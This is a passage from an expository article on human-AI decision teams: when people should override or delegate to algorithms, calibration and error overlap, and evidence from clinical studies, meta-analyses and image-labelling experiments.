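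Underconfidence causes the opposite mistake. Suppose she is right on 90% of such cases but thinks she is right on 75%, and the algorithm is again right on 80%. When they disagree, her true chance of being right is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. She thinks it is 0.15/0.35, or 43%, so she defers to the algorithm. Over 100 disagreements, she gives up about 69 right answers and gains about 31.

A person who always understates her chances overrides the algorithm only when she is more likely to be right, so on average the team does at least as well as the algorithm alone, though it can do worse than she would have done by herself. Overconfidence can make the team do worse than the algorithm alone, as it did in the 1,000 cases.

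A person whose confidence is always 15 points too high can subtract the bias once she has measured it from a record of past cases, although a single correction will rarely fit every kind of case because overconfidence tends to be greater on harder ones (the hard-easy effect). Subtracting the same amount from every case doesn't change which cases she is most confident about. If she is more likely to be right in those cases, she only needs to override the algorithm less often, keeping the overrides she is most confident about.

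Suppose that, in the 1,000 cases, 60 of the overconfident person's 90 most confident overrides were right. He would then know as much about which cases to override as the person who scored 830. With a stricter threshold for overriding, he would make only those 90 overrides and score 830 instead of 780.

Someone who felt equally sure in all 300 disagreements could not improve on the algorithm by subtracting any amount from her confidence. Only a third of her answers in those cases are right, so if she overrode 90 at random, she would on average gain 30 and lose 60, leaving the team with 770. A stricter threshold could prevent that loss by stopping her from overriding at all, but it could not produce a gain. Calibration protected the person whose confidence never varied in the earlier three-person example in the same way.

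### Error overlap

How much a person can add also depends on whether she and the algorithm are wrong on the same cases. In the next table, the person gets 700 of 1,000 cases right throughout and the algorithm gets 800. Only the number of cases both get wrong changes.

| | No shared errors | Independent errors | The example above | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 560 | 600 | 700 |
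| Only the algorithm right | 300 | 240 | 200 | 100 |
| Only the person right | 200 | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Most the team could get right | 1,000 | 940 | 900 | 800 |
| Person's share of right answers in disagreements | 40% | 37% | 33% | 0% |

If their errors overlap completely, the person is wrong in every case where the algorithm is wrong, and in 100 others. Every override is then a mistake, and a person with perfect self-knowledge would never make one. With less overlap, the team's maximum possible accuracy is higher, and any given override is more likely to be right. The person's accuracy and the algorithm's are therefore not enough to predict how much a team could gain from overrides, which can differ greatly between teams with the same accuracies.

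Errors overlap partly because people and algorithms often work from the same information. A radiologist and an algorithm that look at the same X-ray may both mistake a fold of skin for a fracture. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper, splits the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the distortion from how the person uses its recommendation. It measures how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's, and it studies correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping opinions as independent. A radiologist who does this will take the algorithm's agreement as strong confirmation when both have misread the same fold of skin.

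*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists as conditions for complementarity that the person and the algorithm make different errors and that confidence rises with accuracy.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested how much error overlap matters. The researchers took 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each one to four degrees, making 4,800 images. The 145 participants each sorted 200 images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five well-known neural networks from the 2010s sorted the same images. The researchers had made four versions of each network, with different amounts of training on distorted images, so that some versions were worse than people and some were better.

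People and networks found different images hard. On some images, at least four of the five networks were right but at most one of the six people was. On others, all six people were right and highly confident, but at most one network was right. For mildly distorted images, the correlation in the researchers' statistical model was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

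Steyvers and colleagues used the model to merge answers that people and networks had given separately. They counted a person and a network as complementary only if the pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is stricter than the usual test of beating the better of the two working alone. Mixed pairs often passed, even when the person was more accurate than the network or vice versa.

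But they passed only when the two were fairly close in accuracy. In the model, a person or network gives every category a score, and the right category tends to score higher than the others. The size of this advantage relative to the random variation in the scores can be called signal strength. If the person's signal strength is *h*, the network's is *m*, and the correlation between their scores is *ρ*, the best possible combination has a signal strength of:

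√[(*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

The same formula gives the strength of a pair of people or a pair of networks of equal ability, with *h* equal to *m* and the pair's own correlation in place of *ρ*. For their theoretical predictions, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. With these figures, the mixed pair outperforms both other pairs only if the network's signal is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times as strong as the person's. Below that range two people do better, and above it two networks do. If the errors of people and networks were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 0.48 to 2.43.

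The ordinary standard of complementarity is easier to meet in this model. The formula never gives a result below the stronger party's own signal, and the two are equal only when the weaker signal is *ρ* times the stronger. With a correlation of 0.4, for example, a person whose signal is 0.4 times as strong as the network's adds nothing.

The confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted images, merging the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the participants' three-level ratings raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' scores raised it to 72.2%. These gains show what an ideal combination could achieve. The model that combined the answers had learned from images with known answers how accurate the participants and the networks each were, and how their scores were related. A person deciding on her own whether to override an algorithm usually does not know these things.

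### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a person and an algorithm are both perfectly calibrated, but we don't know how their errors overlap. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever is more confident on each case can make the team perform worse than either would alone, and that almost every other rule has the same flaw.

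The theorem is about yes/no questions where each party gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a final answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate party, a much lower standard than complementarity. They show that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same party, except perhaps when another is completely certain. Following the more confident party, averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote among several parties can therefore all do worse than the least accurate party.

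In a small example built using their method of proof, a doctor and an algorithm each estimate the probability that a patient is ill.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor | Algorithm | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ill | 80% | 100% | Ill (right) |
| 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% | Ill (wrong) |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | Ill (right) |
| 8 | Ill | 100% | 80% | Ill (right) |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 80% | Ill (wrong) |
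| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% | Ill (right) |

The doctor is perfectly calibrated. Eight of the ten patients she gives an 80% chance of being ill are ill, as are one of the three she gives a 33% chance and all nine she is certain are ill. The same is true of the algorithm. Each alone gets 19 of the 22 patients right, but following whichever is more confident about each patient gets only 18 right, as does averaging their probabilities.

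The rule fails because the doctor's 80% is correct on average but not when the algorithm gives 33%. Of the ten patients to whom she gives 80%, only two are healthy, and they are the only ones of the ten to whom the algorithm gives 33%. Someone who had kept a record of both probabilities and the outcomes would know that patients with this combination are healthy, and could get all 22 patients right.

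Peng and colleagues conclude that successful combinations need something besides calibration, which can be independent errors or data on how the parties' answers and the truth vary together. Condorcet's jury theorem relies on independent errors. It says that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is more likely right than wrong and they err independently. Some machine-learning systems use the second option, data, to decide which cases to hand to a person. Peng and colleagues consider data more promising because one can't simply assume that a person and an algorithm err independently.

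The broken leg falls under the exception for certainty. When a calibrated person is certain, she is always right, whatever the algorithm's answer. One safe arrangement is therefore to follow the algorithm except where a person spots an obvious mistake. But this is safe only if she really is right whenever she feels certain. A doctor who was wrong as often as the people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 could do worse than the algorithm even if she overrode it only when she felt certain.

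The theorem shows that almost any rule fails in some situation, but not how often such situations arise, and the patients in the example were chosen to make the rule fail. The theorem also assumes that accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers. If the aim is instead to report probabilities with a small squared error, averaging is safe, because the average never does worse than the least accurate party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

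### Correction in seven clinical studies

A doctor can look at the patient as well as compare two probabilities. Without assuming anything about how she decides, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what she must achieve to improve on the algorithm. For each case, they record whether her first answer, the algorithm's answer and her final answer were each right.

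They define two conditions. Human Correction holds if the person is right more than half the time when she keeps her own answer against the algorithm's. Algorithmic Correction holds if the algorithm is right more than half the time when she switches to its answer. As long as she never abandons an answer on which both agree, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. When the algorithm is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough on its own, because a team that beats the algorithm also beats the person. The condition is then the same as *p* > ½ in the override formula.

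The doctor can accept most of the algorithm's right answers and reject most of its wrong ones, and still do worse than the algorithm alone. In the 1,000 cases above, suppose she accepts the algorithm's answer in 110 of the 200 cases where only it is right, and rejects it in 70 of the 100 where only she is right. She then makes 90 wrong overrides and 70 right ones, so the team gets 780 cases right, 20 fewer than the algorithm alone.

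Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven earlier studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Five of the studies used a simulated algorithm. The table shows accuracy in percent and the result of the override formula in percentage points, both calculated from the researchers' counts. Each diagnosis is treated as a yes/no answer, as in their analysis.

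| Study | Doctors alone | Algorithm alone | Together | Share overridden | Overrides that were right | Gain over algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76.3 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 29% | 45% | −3.0 |
| Heart traces | 59.3 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 21% | 41% | −3.6 |
| Gut bleeding | 73.0 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 22% | 37% | −5.6 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 77.7 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 16% | 48% | −0.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 21% | 60% | +4.3 |
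| Colorectal lesions | 76.9 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 15% | 74% | +7.3 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8 | 77.8 | 88.2 | 28% | 69% | +10.4 |

Complementarity appeared in the last three studies, where the doctors on their own were more accurate than the algorithm. The gain should therefore be measured against the doctors' accuracy, and it was 1.6 points for colitis, 3.4 for colorectal lesions and 9.4 for the X-rays. The X-ray result is the least secure because it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, and in 26 of the 288 recorded decisions the final answer differed from one that the doctor and the algorithm had agreed on.

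In the other four studies, the algorithm was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors improved on their own performance but not on the algorithm's. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong algorithm can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its mistakes.

The counts from these four studies suggest overconfidence more than excessive trust in the algorithm. When a doctor's first answer was right and the algorithm's was wrong, doctors kept their own answer between 85% and 91% of the time, more often than in the colitis study (78%) or the colorectal study (64%), both of which achieved complementarity. But when only the algorithm was right, they also kept their own wrong answer between 59% and 84% of the time, compared with 23% in the colorectal study and 19% in the X-ray study. (The colitis study, at 66%, still achieved complementarity,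 helped by doctors who were right in most disagreements.) The counts do not include the doctors' confidence, so they cannot confirm that overconfidence was the cause.

Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern. If the algorithm is more accurate than the doctor, it must be right in most of their disagreements, so if she chose at random which of her answers to keep, most of them would probably be wrong. She has to choose better than at random for more than half of the answers she keeps to be right. In the knee study, the doctors' first answers were right in 44% of disagreements, and the ones they kept were right 46% of the time, barely better than random selection. In the colorectal study, selection raised the figure from 58% to 79%.

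## How often do people and algorithms together beat the better of the two?

In published experiments, people who work with an algorithm usually do better than people who work alone, but they beat both the person alone and the algorithm alone less than half the time. Most of this evidence dates from 2020 or later. Earlier researchers mainly asked whether the person or the algorithm predicts better.

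### The older contest between experts and formulas

Paul Meehl, who came up with the broken-leg example, set off this research with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts of a case in her head. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table always turns the same facts into the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the mechanical method was at least roughly as accurate as the professionals.

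By 1989, nearly 100 studies had compared experts' judgments with those of formulas. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that the formulas did at least as well in virtually all of them. In one of their examples, a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% of cases on their own and in 75% when they also saw a formula's answers, but the formula alone was right in 83%.

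William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than the clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. They did about equally well in the rest.

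These reviews show that formulas are hard to beat, but they provide little evidence about whether a professional who uses a formula can beat the formula alone, because the two can be wrong on different cases.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 results, because many experiments tested several versions of a task or measured performance in several ways.

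The researchers put these different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores across participants, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

On average, people and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (+0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). The experiments therefore produced augmentation but not complementarity on average. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The comparison with the better of the two showed no such pattern.

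In 315 of the results, the task was a decision and the measure was accuracy. The team was more accurate than either party alone in 140 of these (44%), though some of the differences were small enough to be luck. In another 25, the team beat the AI but not the people, who would have done at least as well without it. The average loss is a poor guide to how any one team will do, because the true effects in the researchers' model have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of that loss.

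| Results | Number | *g* against the better of the two | *g* against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

Teams tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. The researchers had not listed which of the two was better as a factor in their preregistered plan, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers happened to choose. Two thirds of the results come from tasks at which the AI was better, and an even split would have put the average close to zero. (Where people were better, the two columns make the same comparison. Their figures differ only because the researchers estimated them with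 models of the whole data set. When they analysed these 121 results separately, both figures were 0.39.)

The second difference is between decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, and creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The average gain in creation tasks rests on 34 results and is not significantly different from zero, although it is significantly different from the loss in decision tasks. This is thin evidence for the claim in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, that on many creative tasks the collaborations were often better than either party alone.

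Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine insight, which people supply, with routine work that an AI can do. In these tasks, the teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, so the AI was usually weaker than the people. That may be a simpler explanation for most of the advantage of creation tasks.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the work between the two in advance. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified images, estimated how well a person would do on each one, and delegated those on which it predicted the person would do better. Together they were right on 84% of the images, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This arrangement doesn't require people to judge their own ability.

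### Do better performers know better when to trust themselves?

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak partners with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. The experiment used the same design for several tasks, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
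| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, explains the contrast by saying that people who are better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it and when to trust themselves. In the paper this is a hypothesis, though many readers have taken it as a finding. The meta-analysis has no measure of self-knowledge that could test it.

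The same pattern can appear without any difference in self-knowledge. Suppose a person does two tasks, each with 1,000 yes/no cases. On the first task, she would get 600 right alone and the AI would get 800. On the second, she would get 800 and the AI 600. Their errors are independent. When the AI disagrees with her, she keeps 90% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, much as doctors did in the clinical studies where the algorithm was stronger.

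On the first task, only she is right in 120 cases and only the AI is right in 320. She keeps 108 of her right answers and 192 of her wrong ones, so the team gets 800 + 108 − 192 = 716 right. On the second task, only she is right in 320 cases and only the AI is right in 120. She gives up 32 right answers and corrects 48 wrong ones, so the team gets 800 − 32 + 48 = 816 right. She is equally good at telling her right answers from her wrong ones on both tasks, but the team gets 84 fewer right than the AI alone on the first and 16 more than she does alone on the second.

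If people in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues had behaved like this, and both tasks were yes/no questions with independent errors, the teams would have scored 67% on the reviews and 84% on the birds. They actually scored 69% and 90%, so this behavior would explain most of the difference between the two tasks. The bird score is 6 points higher than predicted, which suggests that people chose well between their own answers and the AI's on that task. But some participants read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, so they may have learned something about the AI rather than about themselves.

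Malone may still be right, because people who spot fake reviews 55% of the time are close to guessing, which leaves little room for good discrimination. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to record people's confidence in each case. The meta-analysis did not require the studies it included to record this.

### A demanding yardstick

The better of the two is also a slightly unfair opponent, because researchers pick it after seeing both scores. Suppose people and the AI have the same true accuracy, *μ*, and an experiment measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is *σ*. One of them will usually get a lucky score, and that is the one the team has to beat. On average,

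higher of the two scores = *μ* + *σ*/√π ≈ *μ* + 0.56*σ*

If both are truly right 75% of the time and *σ* is 3 points, the higher score averages 76.7%. A team that is also right 75% of the time will appear 1.7 points worse than the better of the two. The bias shrinks quickly when one is clearly better, because luck rarely changes which one scores higher. With a true gap of 10 points, the bias is about 0.01 points.

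The experiments measured accuracy on between 15 and 500 images. If an AI is right 75% of the time overall, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on a random set of 15 images and 2 points on a set of 500. Part of this noise cancels out when the AI is compared with a team that worked on the same images, because they are both right or both wrong wherever the team follows the AI.

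The bias probably makes the overall average look a little worse, but it cannot explain the large losses to stronger AIs. Where the AI was better, it led people by about 1.3 standard deviations on average (the team's gain of 0.74 over people plus its shortfall of 0.54 against the AI), which is a large gap to attribute to luck. An employer has a different problem with this comparison, because she has to decide in advance whether to rely on people or on the AI. If she picks the worse one, she may do worse than the team would have.

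Average performance can also be the wrong thing to measure. A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that people supervise algorithms in radiology and bail decisions mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. A human-AI team could be less accurate than the AI on average and still be the better choice if it avoided enough of these errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity, but most of the experiments they had collected reported only a single score.

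### Did people have enough chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that the 2024 meta-analysis gives too bleak a picture because participants in most of the experiments never found out which of their overrides were right. Without that feedback, people have little reason to change how often they override the algorithm.

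Pairs of researchers went back to the 74 papers and independently recorded how each of the 370 results was obtained. In the typical experiment, participants came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer), in nearly all cases after every trial. These papers supplied 98 of the 370 results.

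| Results | *g* without feedback | *g* with feedback | Estimated difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Berger and colleagues call the evidence that feedback made a difference across all results tentative. The evidence is stronger for AIs that explained their answers, and they found no evidence that feedback mattered for AIs that did not. One interpretation is that an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive until people learn from feedback which explanations to distrust. Even with both feedback and explanations, the interval for the average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the data do not establish that such teams beat the better of the two.

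None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the experiments with feedback may differ from the others in ways that matter more than the feedback. At least 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from one paper, which had people judge beer and Amazon reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test. The paper appears to be a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. A person and an AI together are much less likely to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is about as accurate as the person than when it is far more accurate. But Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original factors added in turn, including whether the person or the AI was better alone, and feedback was still associated with better results.

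The estimate for feedback combined with explanations is based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues count 172 results with explanations, although Vaccaro and colleagues, whose coding they used, count 142.

The version published in 2026 has a milder title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. It adds that averages over a whole session may hide learning. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, participants gradually followed a better AI more closely, but only when they had useful information to learn from.

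### Newer experiments with generative AI

All the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared before July 2023, so they predate today's language models. Many used much simpler systems, and for 65 of the 370 results the researchers simulated the AI's answers. The teams' average result relative to the better of the person or AI alone rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Most of that rise took place between 2020 and 2022, when the teams' gain over people alone hardly changed. The teams failed to beat the AI alone on average in 2020 but beat it easily in 2022. The later experiments may have paired people with AIs that were weaker at the task, so the rise may not be a sign of better teamwork.

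Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers plan to keep updating the results. The first release covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on average. They did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by an average of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), or 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

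The second comparison uses only 171 results from 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Most experiments with generative AI therefore can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done alone. Peer review also takes time, so many of the papers probably tested models much weaker than the best ones now available.

The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted results.

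The new data give less support than the earlier data to the idea that strong performers reliably gain from working with a weaker AI. Teams did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

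Creative work remains more promising. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that generative AI and people were about equally creative on average, and that people working with AI were slightly but consistently more creative than people working alone. Since AI and people were so close, people working with AI are probably also more creative than AI alone, but only experiments that test people, AI and the combination can confirm this.

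## Why do people overrule the algorithm, or keep cases from it, at the wrong times?

People often overrule an algorithm when it is right, or keep for themselves cases that it would have handled better. Both mistakes could come from overconfidence, a dislike of algorithms, or difficulty recognising the cases where the person has the advantage.

### Ignoring a good rule

Professionals often don't use algorithms that could help them. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an equation from the 1980s that helped emergency doctors identify patients with acute heart disease. It was very accurate, but doctors used it for only 2.8% of patients when its use was optional. In another study the paper cites, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a simple equation for rating bonds.

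Low use alone is not evidence of overconfidence. A doctor may find the equation tedious or feel that judging the patient is her job. She may also know that the equation is right more often than she is, but be unable to tell whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, found a sign of overconfidence. They quizzed participants on the rules of baseball, then asked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Participants saw each player's batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and his team's position in the standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time.

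Participants who knew more about baseball were more confident in their answers, but they followed this rule less often and got fewer of the awards right than those who had done badly on the quiz. Their knowledge of baseball was relevant, but it apparently didn't help them recognise the years when the rule would fail.

This result is a correlation, so other explanations are possible. People who know a lot about baseball may enjoy working out the answer, or feel that they shouldn't need a formula. The same problem affects a 1996 study by Whitecotton, in which financial analysts who were more confident in their forecasting relied less on a decision aid.

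Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to change people's confidence to see whether their use of an algorithm would also change. Participants read five facts about a prospective juror and judged whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. The "jurors" were real respondents to a large American survey, so the researchers knew the answers. Participants also estimated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each judgement was right. They could look at the answers from an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. Lowering participants' confidence should make them use the equation more if overconfidence was keeping them from it, but should make little difference if they were avoiding it out of professional pride or dislike.

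In all three experiments, participants seldom looked at the equation, did worse than it, and were highly overconfident. In the first two experiments, neither telling people the right answers nor showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence. In the third, a stronger version of the feedback comparing confidence with accuracy made participants less overconfident, and they relied more on the equation and made better judgements.

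This result is better evidence that overconfidence causes people to neglect algorithms than the baseball study is, although it comes from the only experiment in which the researchers managed to reduce overconfidence. But participants could have improved just by copying the equation more often, without getting better at judging individual cases.

### Delegating images to an algorithm

Fügener and colleagues studied more closely how people choose individual cases. In their first experiment, 449 online workers labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible labels for each photograph. Each label came with 13 example pictures. The algorithm, a neural network, labelled 77 of the photographs correctly.

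Some participants labelled every image themselves. Others could delegate an image to the algorithm. They knew how accurate it was but never saw its answers. They earned five cents for every right answer, whether it was theirs or the algorithm's.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Algorithm alone | 77.0% |
| People delegating to the algorithm | 74.0% |
| Algorithm delegating to people | 87.0% |
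| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did 2.4 points better than people who could not, but this difference could be due to chance. Those who could delegate would have earned more on average by delegating everything.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers measured each image's difficulty by the share of people working alone who labelled it correctly. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people got right, participants sensibly delegated more as the images got harder. The trend line rises from about 2% delegation for images that everyone got right to about 18% for images that 70% got right. On the 41 harder images, the line is flat at about 18%, so people were no more likely to delegate an image that one person in ten could label correctly than one that six in ten could.

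Perhaps people did not know a good rule for delegating, or did not want to delegate. A second experiment with 453 new participants tested both possibilities. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image they rated below 4. For the third group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

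| Group | Share of images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The advice more than doubled delegation, but neither the advice nor the enforced rule made people significantly more accurate than the algorithm alone. The enforced rule beat free choice by 2.7 points, a difference that was just statistically significant.

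### Did people lack metaknowledge?

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, attributes people's poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge. They "were not able to assess their own capabilities correctly".

Taken literally, this is too strong, because people's certainty was clearly related to their accuracy. Among the images that the free-choice group kept, people were right on 43% of those they rated 1 for certainty, 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4.

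It also helped them to delegate. If the people under the enforced rule had delegated a third of the images at random, their expected accuracy would have been about 73.5%, since people alone scored 71.7% and the algorithm scored 77%. They actually scored 77.5%, so choosing by certainty was worth about 4 points. (This takes the accuracy of people alone from the first experiment, which used the same images and similar participants.)

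They still gained almost nothing over the algorithm because they were only slightly more accurate than it on the images they kept. They kept 66.5% of the images and finished 0.5 points ahead, so by the formula for kept cases, *k*(*h* − *a*), their accuracy on those images was 0.5/0.665, or about 0.8 points, higher than the algorithm's. Both they and the algorithm were usually right about those images.

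The averages from the first experiment imply that, out of 100 images, a typical person and the algorithm were both right on about 59, only the algorithm was right on 18, only the person was right on 13, and both were wrong on 10. The next table's split of these images into "certain" and "unsure" is invented for illustration, but it fits the published results fairly well.

| | Certain, so she keeps it | Unsure, so she delegates it | Total |
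|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Only the algorithm right | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

This person is right on 58 of the 67 images she keeps (87%) and would have been right on only 14 of the 33 she delegates (42%), so her certainty is a good guide to when she is right. But the algorithm would also have got 50 of those 58 images right. Keeping the 67 images therefore adds 8 correct labels that the algorithm would have missed, and loses 7 that only the algorithm would have got right. The algorithm gets 20 of the delegated images right, which brings the team's total to 78, one more than the algorithm would get alone.

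Her certainty mostly reflects which images are easy for her, and those tend to be easy for the algorithm too. To gain more, she would have to recognise the images on which she is right and the algorithm is wrong. Someone who never sees the algorithm's answers has little chance to learn which images those are.

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that people's average certainty about the harder images was about 2.8 out of 4, however hard the image was. But an average can hide what individuals know. A dog breeder who is certain about a rare breed, and right, shows good metaknowledge even if most people get that image wrong. On the other hand, the rise from 43% to 87% covers easy and hard images together, so it may partly reflect people's ability to tell easy images from hard ones. To find out whether people can recognise their own right answers on hard images, researchers would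 have to compare how certain each person was when right and when wrong on those images.

People also failed to use the knowledge they had. The enforced group rated about a third of their images below 4, but people who chose freely delegated only 13% of theirs. They kept some images they admitted having almost no idea about, and got most of these wrong. Enforcing the rule gained 2.7 points, which is a rough measure of how much people lost by not acting on what they knew. Better metaknowledge would not have recovered those points unless people had also acted on it.

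### When the algorithm delegates

The algorithm did much better with a similar rule. For each image, it gave its preferred label a score, which can be read as the probability that the label is right. It delegated the image whenever this score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Its scores averaged 76.9% and it was right on 77% of the images, so its net confidence was almost zero.

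Delegating images to people raised the algorithm's accuracy from 77% to 87%. Only 3 of the 146 people paired with it made the result worse than the algorithm alone. Even people who were weak at the task usually helped, because the algorithm gave them images that it would often have got wrong itself.

No participant received images from the algorithm, however. People in this condition labelled all 100 images on their own, and the researchers later calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had used their answers for its low-scoring images. The calculation is a fair estimate for people working through a mixed set, but a worker who saw only the low-scoring images might concentrate harder, or might get tired and give up.

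The comparison with people's delegation is also slightly unfair because the algorithm started from a higher accuracy. It is fairer to compare how much of the possible gain over working alone each achieved. Perfect delegation would have added about 13 points to the algorithm's accuracy, and its rule added 10. For people, perfect delegation would have added about 18 points, and the enforced rule added about 6. The algorithm's scores were therefore a much better guide to delegation than people's certainty ratings, although people had only four levels to choose from and the algorithm had a continuous scale.

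Fügener and colleagues repeated the test with low-resolution images, which were harder than those the algorithm had learned from. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people alone scored 48%. When the algorithm delegated images to people using the best threshold, accuracy rose to about 63%. The researchers found that threshold by trying many values after the experiment, but every value below 0.95 gave higher accuracy than either people or the algorithm alone. People who could delegate to the algorithm did so for only 7.6% of the images and scored 51%.

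### Quiz players who chose well

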